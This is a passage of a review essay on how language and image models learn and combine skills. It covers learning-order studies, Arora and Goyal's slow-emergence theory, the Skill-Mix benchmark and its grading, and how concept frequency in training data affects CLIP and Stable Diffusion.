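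With a fixed threshold, however, the order in which a model appears to learn tasks depends partly on how well it eventually does them. Suppose accuracy on two tasks starts to rise at the same time, but levels off at 95% on one and 82% on the other. The second task will usually cross 80% later. If it is harder for every model, all models will show the same order, even though each began to learn the two tasks together. Tying unlearned tasks for last place has a similar effect. Some of the agreement behind the 0.81 therefore comes from the same tasks being difficult for all the models.

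A fairer comparison would apply relative thresholds only to tasks that both models eventually do well. The paper reports no such comparison, and the correlations within families are inconclusive. When the threshold is half of a model's best performance, correlations between Pythia models are still 0.75 to 0.87, but those between OLMo-2 models are only 0.43 to 0.58.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide independent support for a shared order. For each of 1,418 checkpoints, they compared the probabilities it gave to words in ordinary sentences with simple statistics of the training text. These statistics included how common a word is and its 5-gram probability, which estimates how likely the word is from the four words before it.

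Early in training, a model's predictions mostly follow how common each word is. Word frequency then matters less and longer word sequences matter more, until both influences begin to stabilise. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases in models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, across two training datasets and three kinds of network, although the timing varied. When they trained all three kinds on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. The models of the two less common kinds had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens.

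None of this involves composite tasks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may mainly determine the phases. Models can therefore learn things in the same order even when those things are not parts and wholes.

### Function vectors and reconstructed learning curves

Liu and colleagues reconstructed the learning curves of composites using function vectors, lists of numbers that summarise a model's internal activity during a particular task. To make each vector, they gave the model prompts with solved examples, recorded its activity at the last position before the answer, and averaged the recordings from the prompts it answered correctly.

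Liu and colleagues followed the method of Todd and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that such a vector can make a model perform a task without any examples in the prompt. That method averages the output of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Liu and colleagues did this for only one of nine models. For the other eight, they averaged the entire internal state at one layer, which may also reflect incidental features such as the format of the answer.

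For each estimate, they held out one composite and compared its vector with those of the other tasks. The similarity between two tasks depends on the distance d between their vectors:

similarity = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A regression turns the similarities into a weight w for each of the other tasks, and the estimate at training step t is a weighted sum:

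estimated accuracy(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

Here a₁(t) is the model's accuracy on the first of those tasks at step t, and so on. The weights stay the same throughout training.

When the sum included both simple and composite tasks, the average R² over 26 composites was between about 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² here is the squared correlation between the estimated and actual curves, so an estimate can score well by rising at the right time even if its level is wrong. Two curves that both start low and rise will usually correlate to some extent, and the paper includes no simple baseline for comparison, such as the average curve of the other composites, so it is hard to judge how much the vectors contributed.

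When the sum included only the simple tasks, the mean error rose from about 0.105 to 0.240. R² changed much less, falling from 0.75 to 0.69 on average across the nine models and rising in two of them. The simple tasks thus predicted fairly well when a composite would improve, but poorly how accurate the model would be. Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that the learning curves of composites share something that their parts don't capture. One possible explanation is the difficulty of carrying out two operations in a row.

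The result counts against deriving wholes from parts in this particular way, but the method limits how much it shows. Many composite tasks closely resemble one another. When the held-out task is to translate from English to French and capitalise the result, the sum can include the same task with Spanish. Removing the composites also removes these similar tasks, so the error could rise even without a general bottleneck.

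The other is that a sum with fixed weights cannot reproduce a product. Suppose a composite followed the product rule exactly. When both of its parts had an accuracy of 0.5, the composite's accuracy would be 0.25, so the weights would have to add up to 0.5. When both parts reached 0.9, the composite would be at 0.81, and the weights would have to add up to 0.9. No fixed weights satisfy both conditions. The simple tasks could therefore have done badly in this test even if every composite followed the product rule. To check the rule itself, researchers could multiply the accuracies of the parts at each checkpoint and compare the result with the composite's accuracy, but Liu and colleagues report no such calculation.

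The method also can't forecast a skill that a model entirely lacks, because a function vector is an average over correct answers and can't be computed until the model gets some right.

### Where the order could come from

Even if models all learned skills in exactly the same order, that would not establish why. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews several competing accounts. In one, the quantization model, a network learns skills in order of how often they are useful for prediction. In another, learning one skill triggers learning the next. In a third, broad training supplies what a narrower skill needs.

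Frequency alone could produce much of the order that Liu and colleagues found. Ordinary text contains many gerunds and many capital letters, but fewer gerunds in capitals. A model that learned common patterns before rare ones would learn this combination last, whether or not learning it depended on learning the parts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found a compatible order on a broader scale. In a model trained on mixed data, tokens from books, papers and general web pages were learned earliest on average. Mathematics and knowledge-oriented text came next, followed by explicit reasoning, question answering and code. The paper attributes this order to models learning simpler, more reusable patterns before rarer, more abstract ones, an explanation that combines frequency with difficulty.

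The apparent order also depends on how researchers test for a skill. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that checkpoints gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "I love books." and "I love book." Pythia models' preference for the correct form began to grow before 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By the end of training, the models favoured correct forms by a factor of about 30 to 35.

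That is earlier than most of the checkpoints Liu and colleagues used. By the time a model passes their gerund test, it has probably long favoured correct verb forms in running text. The later gain would then be the ability to infer the task from a few examples and produce a form on request.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also conclude that models master word forms before word meanings, though this conclusion is less secure. To track the learning of meaning, they measure how closely a word's internal representation resembles the one in the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this resemblance started increasing well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. But a representation may keep changing after the model can already use the word properly, so the measure could suggest that models learn meanings later than they do.

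Some evidence that parts form first comes from a model's internal representations. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) studied how OLMo-2-7B finds facts about people mentioned in a prompt. At 5 billion training tokens, the model's representation of a question behaved as if it depended on which person the question named. Early in pretraining, the representation changed to reflect the order in which the prompt mentioned the people, which can be used to locate the right fact. The model became able to use this order information only later. This finding fits the parts-first claim more closely than accuracy scores do, because the order information is part of the mechanism itself, but it concerns only one skill in one model.

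All of these studies observe ordinary pretraining, so they can't identify a cause. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) intervenes by recording a training path from one model and replaying it for another.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) varied the training that came before pretraining and measured the effect with tasks from Liu and colleagues. They pretrained four models of 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One started from random weights. The other three first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data: formal logic for one, nested brackets for another, and procedures such as sorting for the third.

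All four models became about equally good at predicting text. The logic-trained model's average loss was only about 0.01 lower than the randomly initialized model's, but its final mean accuracy on 17 tasks was 87.4%, against 77.3%. It was also the first to reach 80%, and its lead was especially clear in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks.

The logic data contained no English gerunds or plurals, and Cheng and colleagues discarded the model's symbol vocabulary before the English training began. The advantage must therefore have come from something more general than the named component skills. The result is small-scale, and the comparison includes only tasks on which at least one of the models reached 80%, 17 in all. Withholding a component skill from the training text would directly test whether a model must learn the part before the whole, but neither Cheng and colleagues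 nor Liu and colleagues did this.

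## The Skill-Mix test of whether larger models combine more skills

One claim about emergence is that larger models can combine more skills in a single piece of text, including combinations that never appeared in their training data. Under this claim, each tenfold increase in scale should double the number of skills that a model can combine equally well.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) derived the claim that larger models combine more skills mathematically, without training a network. The toy element is their assumption about how text is produced. Later that year, both helped test the idea on chatbots with a benchmark called Skill-Mix.

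### Text as a random mixture of skills

Arora and Goyal divide language into text pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long, and assume that understanding a piece takes exactly k skills. They draw this as a graph with skills on one side, texts on the other, and a line from each text to every skill it requires. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations, so the text has a line to each of these skills.

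Multiple-choice questions measure competence. After the sentence above, the question might be "Who feared violence?" A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require both. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, even if the model failed at only one, so the measure tends to understate what the model can do.

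The theory takes the scaling law as given. Arora and Goyal use a published fit:

L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.61 is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of language, and the other two terms make up the excess loss. "Tenfold scale" here means ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which takes about a hundred times as much computation. This increase shrinks the two terms by factors of 2.2 and 1.9, so the excess loss roughly halves.

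Arora and Goyal get from loss to skills by assuming that a model's average loss on the questions tracks its excess loss in predicting text to within a factor of about 1.1. The intuition is reasonable, because a model split evenly between "councilmen" and "demonstrators" has an excess loss of ln 2 on that question, and the same confusion should cause errors in predicting nearby words. But they prove only that wherever the excess loss is ε, there is some artificial two-option question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). If mistakes fell with the square root of excess loss, halving them would take a fourfold reduction in excess loss, and each doubling of the number of skills combined would need about a hundredfold increase in scale instead of tenfold.

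The proof depends most heavily on random mixing, the assumption that the k skills in each text are drawn independently. Some skills can be more common than others, and mathematics and newspapers can form separate collections, but within a collection no two skills occur together more often than by chance.

Natural text is unlikely to meet this condition. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, labelled instructions with the skills they involve and grouped skills that often occur together. They wrote 4,000 training examples from combinations that respected these groups. Training on these examples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 34.2 to 36.3 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Training on the same number of examples from a method that pairs skills at random lowered the score from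 34.2 to 30.8. The two methods may differ in other ways, but the result fits the common-sense view that nobody would naturally write many of the random combinations.

### From fewer mistakes to larger combinations

A low average error rate doesn't guarantee competence on each skill. A model that makes mistakes on 5% of texts could, in principle, fail on every text that needs sarcasm. For any pattern of mistakes, the main theorem limits how far they can concentrate on particular skills.

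Let θ be the share of texts on which the model makes a mistake. At least a fraction 1 − α of skills then have a failure rate no higher than βθ, provided that

H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ ‖ α)

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), and D(x ‖ α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)). The left side reflects the number of ways to choose which texts the model gets wrong. The right side reflects how unlikely it is that the lines from any one such set pile up on the worst-hit skills. When the right side is larger, almost no randomly mixed collection of texts contains a set of mistakes that concentrated.

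If each text needs 8 skills, the condition gives these guarantees:

| Texts with a mistake | Minimum success rate on at least 80% of skills |
|---|---|
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 44% |

To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts at random, two at a time. If 5% of the original texts contain a mistake, at most 10% of the joined texts do. Each joined text needs 16 random skills, which they regroup as 8 random pairs. Counting each pair as one skill gives the same problem as before, with 8 skills per text and mistakes in 10% of texts. The model that errs on 5% of texts therefore has the same 69% guarantee for pairs as the model that errs on 10% has for single skills. A tenfold increase in scale halves the mistakes, so it doubles the number of skills per combination at equal competence. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four.

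Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at individual skills, a model scaled up to 10 trillion tokens should be good at most groups of eight, because the number of skills it can combine has doubled three times. There are roughly 10^32 such groups, so the training data can't have contained more than a tiny fraction of them.

In this account, the number of skills grows gradually, in proportion to scale raised to the power 0.3, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

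The joining step also uses "combine" loosely. A joined text keeps the questions from its two halves and adds no new ones, so no question requires the reader to connect them. A model can succeed on a pair by using one skill in each half. The theorem guarantees that a model will usually succeed when both skills are needed somewhere in the same text, but not that it can apply one skill to the result of another, as it must to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

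### How Skill-Mix works

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed *SKILL-MIX* to test whether a model can combine skills in a short text. They collected 101 skills from textbooks and Wikipedia, covering logic, rhetoric, literary devices, everyday physics and reasoning about other minds. They left out skills that appear in almost any text and those that rarely fit with others, such as situational irony. They also chose 100 fairly rare topics, such as beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. Each test item draws k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to show all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences about the topic.

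For one item, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. (A statistical syllogism draws a conclusion about a particular case from a generalisation that is mostly true.) GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who called the fight a dance, said his victory was as certain as an object's fall, reasoned that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and said that only uneven ground could make him lose. The answer showed all four skills but was one sentence too long, and GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its work. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they averaged more than seven minutes per item.

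For k = 5, there are about 79 million sets of skills and 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, so nobody could prepare a model for each one separately. To make it harder to train for the test, Yu and colleagues published only 10 of the skills and 10 of the topics.

A language model grades the answers, giving one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. Yu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 as the grader and spot-checked its grades. For each value of k, they gave most models 100 combinations and collected three answers to each. GPT-4 graded each answer three times, and only the best of the three answers counted.

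### The scores of 2023

The table shows the percentage of combinations for which a model's best answer received full marks from GPT-4. A dash means the researchers stopped testing because the model had already scored too low.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
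| Falcon-180B-Chat | 27 | 0 | 3 | – | – |
| Xwin-LM-70B | 42 | 22 | 9 | 8 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |

Some models named the skill they were supposed to demonstrate, for example by having a character call something a red herring. When Yu and colleagues stopped giving points for this, GPT-4's score for five skills dropped from 36% to 24%. They then also excluded the 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of passages in RedPajama, a large open training corpus. GPT-4's scores for two to four skills hardly changed, but its score for five fell to 12% and its score for six to 8%. Every other model scored 6% or less on three skills and zero on four. The theory implies that models become proficient in common skills sooner, so it correctly predicts that the test gets harder without them.

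The scores don't fit the simplest version of the product rule. GPT-4 showed both skills in 97% of the two-skill combinations. If it had been equally reliable on each skill when asked for six, it would have shown all six in 70% to 91% of cases, depending on how correlated the results of the three attempts were. The actual figure was 29%. The length limit rises from one sentence for two skills to five for six, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. As in the running sums that Sinha and colleagues tested, a model's reliability on each part depends on how much else it has to do.

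### How far the grader determines the result

Yu and colleagues repeated the grading with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on 30 combinations. LLaMA-2 gave full marks to 47% of its own three-skill answers, while GPT-4 gave full marks to 2% of them. Grading with LLaMA-2 also raised GPT-4's five-skill score from 36% to 63%. GPT-4 ranked first on three or more skills under both graders, but the two sets of marks differed widely on how many skills the weaker models could combine. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 the more accurate grader, but noted that graders tended to give higher marks to models from their own family. GPT-4's marks for itself may therefore be somewhat too high.

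In a small check against human graders, five language researchers marked five GPT-4 answers, or 35 individual points in all. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's mark differed from the human mean by 0.257 on average, while the standard deviation among the humans was 0.261. Yu and colleagues conclude that machine and human graders make similar errors. The comparison mainly shows that the marks are unreliable in general, because an answer with four skills counts as a success only if it gets all seven points.

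### Whether the scores show a doubling

One comparison in the table closely matches the predicted doubling. GPT-4 scored 52% on four skills and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 53% on two, so GPT-4 combined twice as many skills about equally well. The theory would predict this result if GPT-4 were about ten times the scale of GPT-3.5-turbo. But OpenAI has not published the size of either model or how much training data it used, so the match can't confirm the theory.

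The LLaMA-2 models allow a cleaner comparison because Meta published their sizes and trained all three on the same data. Yu and colleagues report that scores drop off at two skills for the 7-billion-parameter model and at three for the 13- and 70-billion ones. The number of parameters increased tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the training data stayed at two trillion tokens. The scaling law above therefore implies that excess loss fell by a factor of about 1.4, so the theory predicts about 1.4 times as many skills. An increase from two to three is compatible with that, but also with many other growth rates, because the test counts only whole skills and nearly all the scores are close to zero. In the main table, the 13-billion-parameter model even scored higher than the 70-billion one on three and four skills, by margins small enough to be noise.

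Tuning after pretraining also makes it hard to attribute differences in score to scale. Xwin-LM-70B and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat start from the same base model, but on three skills Xwin-LM-70B scored 22% and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 2%. (Some of Xwin-LM-70B's answers suggest that its makers tuned it on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may also have raised its scores with the grader.) Falcon-180B-Chat, with more than twice as many parameters, scored 0%. These differences are as large as any that the theory attributes to scale.

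Skill-Mix also differs from Arora and Goyal's theorem in that it tests writing. The theorem is about understanding text like that in the training data, and Arora and Goyal leave writing to future work. The Skill-Mix prompt gives a definition and an example of every skill. This helps to separate combining skills from remembering what their names mean, but it also favors models that are good at following long instructions.

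The theory predicted before the test that stronger models would combine more skills. They did, although most accounts of why larger models are better would have implied the same. The theory's more distinctive prediction is how fast the number of combined skills grows with scale, which Skill-Mix has not tested. A direct test would need a family of models whose parameters and data both grow by known factors and which all receive the same tuning.

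### Whether GPT-4's combinations were new

Yu and colleagues also estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and topics that had never occurred together in its training data. If they are right, this is evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely recombine text they have seen.

The argument is a count. After removing the common skills, they estimated from samples of RedPajama that an average skill appears in at most 1.44% of three-sentence passages, and an average topic in at most 0.22%. The whole corpus contains at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that contain a given set of five skills and a given topic is

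0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

The corpus can therefore cover at most about 7% of the possible combinations, but GPT-4 received full marks on 12%. Even if it had succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its successes would have been on new combinations. With six skills, the corpus covers at most 0.1% of combinations, and GPT-4 scored 8%.

This method is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the worst about which combinations GPT-4 got right. But the margin for five skills is small. A score of 12% on 100 combinations has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 20%, and the interval would be wider if the score covers only the combinations from the original 100 that included no common skill.

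The independence assumption is also doubtful. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills. If sets of five skills occurred together 1.8 times as often as independence implies, the corpus could cover all of GPT-4's correct answers. A corpus larger than about 2.1 trillion tokens could also cover them all. RedPajama has 1.2 trillion, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data.

Passage length is a further problem, because Yu and colleagues measured how often skills appear in three-sentence passages, but a five-skill answer can have four sentences. If a four-sentence passage is a third more likely to contain each skill, the expected number of passages rises from 0.07 to 0.29, well above GPT-4's score. The six-skill result is much more robust. It holds after the same length correction, and the corpus could cover all the correct answers only if skills occurred together about 80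 times as often as they would if they were independent.

A larger issue is that the estimate counts combinations of skills with a topic, which makes each combination much rarer. If the topic is ignored, the same figures imply that an average set of five skills could appear up to 31 times in the corpus (0.0144^5 × 50 billion). The calculation therefore can't show that GPT-4 combined five skills it had never seen together, because it may have seen them in passages about other topics. Even for six skills, the expected number of passages on any topic could be as high as 0.45 per set, so the worst-case argument no longer proves that any of the sets were new, although many of them probably were.

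### Training smaller models to combine skills

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested whether a small amount of extra training helps LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct combine more skills. It should make little difference if scale alone determines how many skills a model can combine. The researchers had GPT-4 answer Skill-Mix items with one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 answers that earned full marks, and trained the two smaller models on them. They then tested the models on items with up to five skills, giving no points for naming a skill.

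The table shows the percentage of combinations on which LLaMA-2-13B-Chat received full marks, with skills drawn from the complete list:

| Extra training on texts with | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One skill | 88 | 27 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| One or two skills | 96 | 51 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| One, two or three skills | 96 | 65 | 33 | 15 | 6 |

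The product rule that Okawa and colleagues proposed assumes that a network with all the parts can combine them without further learning. That assumption failed in the second row. Training on single skills almost doubled the model's success with them, from 46% to 88%. Under the assumption, its success with pairs should have risen to between 59% and 77%, depending on how independent the three attempts were, but it rose only from 24% to 27%. Part of the shortfall may come from the format, since the model has one sentence whether it must show one skill or two. The size of the gap also depends on the model. Mistral gained more from the single-skill texts, and its three-skill score rose from 6% to 20%.

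In the last row, models trained on texts that combine at most three skills succeed at combining four and five. Zhao and colleagues note that this goes beyond the theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts. They propose that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills.

To test that idea, they held back 48 skills of logic, reasoning, physics and social understanding from the combined texts, which used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. After training, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's score for combining three held-out skills rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral's rose from 8% to 49%. For combining five, Mistral's score rose from 1% to 13%. The held-out skills did appear one at a time in the single-skill texts, so only their combinations were new to the extra training.

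A more modest explanation is that the models learned the style of a good Skill-Mix answer, which is short and dense and doesn't name the skills. The single-skill texts partly control for this, because they came from the same source with nearly the same instructions but helped much less. But they couldn't teach a model to fit several skills into one passage, which may be a knack specific to this kind of writing.

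Grader bias doesn't explain the gains. GPT-4 wrote the training texts and marked the test, so Zhao and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus mark the LLaMA answers. Its marks were higher than GPT-4's but showed a similar improvement, from 7% to 57% on three skills. The team didn't repeat the training with different seeds because of the cost, so small differences between rows of the table may be chance.

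They also compared two training sets to separate the effect of the number of texts from that of the number of skills in each text. One set contained about 10,000 texts with one or two skills. The other had 8,000, of which about 2,000 combined three. Training on the smaller set led to scores of 30% on three skills and 11% on four, compared with 17% and 1% for the larger set. Arora and Goyal had predicted a similar effect for pretraining, where text that uses more skills per passage should produce more competence at the same loss.

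These results make it hard to treat a Skill-Mix score as a measure of scale. After the extra training, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 54% on three skills. Under the same rule against naming skills, Yu and colleagues had found scores of 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 63% for GPT-4. Training on about 14,000 examples had closed most of a gap that the theory would attribute to scale.

### Skill combination in newer models

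The models that Yu and colleagues tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark to study small models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) tests whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct can combine two skills that it learned separately, with GPT-5 as the grader. The skills are modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q) and statistical syllogism, chosen because the model did poorly on them before it was trained on them.

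For stronger models, Wei, Du and colleagues provide scores on SkillBench, a test they built with their own method for combining skills. Its tasks involve long chains of reasoning and the use of tools. The scores run from 0 to 10:

| Model | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.69 | 8.84 | 8.66 | 8.17 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.42 | 8.08 | 8.19 | 8.00 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.87 | 7.89 | 7.59 | 6.81 |
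| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.50 | 4.89 | 5.29 | 5.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.24 | 4.81 | 5.24 | 4.97 |

On SkillBench, GPT-5.2's average score fell by only about half a point as the number of skills rose from two to seven, whereas GPT-4's Skill-Mix score fell from 94% to 29% as the number rose from two to six. The two declines aren't comparable, because the Skill-Mix figures count only perfect answers, which makes any loss of reliability look much steeper than it would in an average.

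Wei, Du and colleagues' figures only weakly support their interpretation that scores decline consistently beyond four skills. Qwen2.5-7B scored the same on six skills as on two, so adding skills may not make SkillBench tasks much harder. The results for the two Qwen models also give little support to the idea that scale matters more as combinations get larger, since the 32-billion-parameter model led the 7-billion one by 0.26 points on two skills, 0.05 on six and 0.19 on seven.

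## Whether concept frequency limits what models can combine

GPT-4 did worse on Skill-Mix when Yu and colleagues left skills that are common in web text out of the test. This suggests that a model can combine a skill with others more easily if its training data contain many examples of it. Okawa and colleagues tested a similar idea in their toy image generator by changing how many training pictures showed a particular concept. Emergence here means that an ability appears as the amount of relevant data increases.

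One experiment varied the number of large blue circles from 0 to 300, and another varied the number of large red triangles over the same range. The standard training set had no other blue pictures and no other triangles, so the network could learn the colour or the shape only from these examples. It learned to change the colour after about 10 pictures, but learned to change the shape only once the number of triangles passed a threshold. In both experiments, the network needed more pictures to draw held-out combinations than to draw the classes in its training set.

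If the result transfers, large models should have a critical frequency, meaning a number of examples below which they can't use a concept. They should also need more examples of a concept to use it in new combinations than in familiar ones. Okawa and colleagues concluded from the critical frequency that developers who want to stop a model from drawing harmful content might not have to remove every picture of it, as long as the number left is below the threshold.

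The toy model's threshold of ten pictures can't itself carry over to much larger datasets. Ten pictures were about one in 500 of the toy training set, and the same share of a dataset with two billion pictures would be four million.

### How accuracy rises with concept frequency

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of concept frequency in large models. It covers 24 image generators and 10 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the best match from captions such as "a photo of a goldfish".

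Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly objects but also some actions and scenes, and counted how often each appeared in five training datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They counted a captioned picture only if one program found the concept's name in the caption and another tagged the concept in the picture. Checking both mattered because in 5% to 36% of the examples, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no listed concept in common.

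For every type of model and task, average performance rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of concept frequency. For a concept with f examples, this log-linear relation is

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ f

where b is the gain from ten times as many examples. The table compares an invented log-linear curve, with a and b both equal to 10 percentage points, with an invented threshold at 5,000 examples:

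| Examples of the concept | Log-linear accuracy | Extra examples for the last 10 points | Accuracy with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – | 5% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 | 80% |

On the log-linear curve, each equal gain in performance requires ten times as many examples as the one before, and performance doesn't jump at any particular frequency. If there is a threshold just above 5,000 examples, the model doesn't improve between 100 and 5,000, then makes the entire gain over the next few.

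A frequent concept is also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain the trend even if frequency itself had no effect. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a dataset of 200 million. CLIP's accuracy fell, but the log-linear trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated pictures with a different distribution of concepts.

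These checks don't rule out differences in difficulty between rare and common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, on which CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard set of common objects. The rare concepts included the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which might be hard to tell from similar species however many pictures a model had seen. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so scale seems to narrow the gap.

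Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, report a result closer to the threshold seen in toy models. They studied three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on 2.3 billion or 5.85 billion captioned pictures. For each of several hundred people and artists, they had the model generate 1,000 pictures and measured how closely these resembled the training pictures. They conclude that the model starts to imitate a face after 234 to 527 training pictures and an artist's style after 112 to 241.

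The method largely assumes that a threshold exists. Verma and colleagues sorted the people or artists by frequency, used an algorithm to divide the sequence wherever the average score changed significantly, and took the first division as the threshold. A gradual rise can also produce such divisions, so finding one doesn't establish a jump. Human ratings agreed with the threshold for 82.5% of the celebrities tested, but half of those tested were below it and half above, and a gradual rise would also produce considerable agreement.

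The exceptions show that such counts can be misleading. The model imitated the actress Thandiwe Newton fairly well, although only 172 pictures used that name, which is below the threshold for celebrities. Another 12,177 pictures used the spelling "Thandie". The model imitated Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 pictures, only six of which showed her alone. Anyone who relied on a threshold to filter harmful content would have to find every name for that content and allow for some pictures being more informative than others.

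### Whether combinations cost more than their parts

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, asked whether CLIP recognises an object less reliably when it appears next to something it rarely accompanies. Counting pairs alone would not answer this, because rare pairs often contain rare objects. They therefore used pointwise mutual information, which compares the actual frequency of a pair with the frequency expected by chance:

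PMI = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Suppose "broom" and "dustpan" each occur in one caption in 10,000. By chance, both would occur in one caption in 100 million. If both actually occur in one caption in 100,000, the ratio of actual to chance frequency is 1,000, so the PMI is high.

Qu and Xie generated pictures of 200,000 pairs of concepts and tested whether CLIP could identify one object in each picture. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, than for the 5% with the lowest. Every word in the study occurred more than 10,000 times in the training captions, so the gap is unlikely to come from a shortage of examples of the individual concepts. Across four versions of CLIP trained on the same data, the gap shrank only from 14.8 points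 in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

The program that drew the pictures had also learned from existing images, so it may have drawn unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie partly avoided this problem by pasting a small picture of the second object into real photographs, and the gap was then 10 points. Further training on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new ones, but hardly helped with the fully generated pictures. CLIP may have learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at unusual pairs in general.

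Some of the 14-point gap, though, may come from familiar pairs being easier to recognize, rather than from difficulty combining concepts. A dustpan makes it more likely that the long object beside it is a broom, so a good classifier would use it as a clue. Qu and Xie found a related bias in LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model. When the correct answer to a question about a picture was "yes", LLaVA answered correctly more often if the concepts in the question usually occur together.

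In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), new combinations seem to reduce performance much less. CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. Wiedemer and colleagues picked out the examples whose objects had all appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. CLIP did about as well on these examples as on familiar combinations when searching for photographs, and slightly worse when searching for captions.

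They could also predict performance on new combinations from the geometric mean of the single objects' frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. If one object has 1,000 training examples and the other has 100,000, the geometric mean is 10,000. Adding 9,000 examples of the rarer object raises it to about 31,600, while adding 9,000 of the more common one raises it only to about 10,400. On this account, the best way to improve performance on a new combination is to add examples of its rarest object.

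One weakness is that a combination of three or more objects counted as new even if every pair in it had occurred in training. The test photographs also showed objects that occur together in real life, whereas Qu and Xie included pairs that never occur in the captions. The greater difficulty seen in the toy model therefore seems to transfer poorly to ordinary combinations, but may still apply to unusual ones. Both studies test whether CLIP recognises combinations, which may be easier than drawing them, as the toy network had to.

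### Numbers and rare facts in language models
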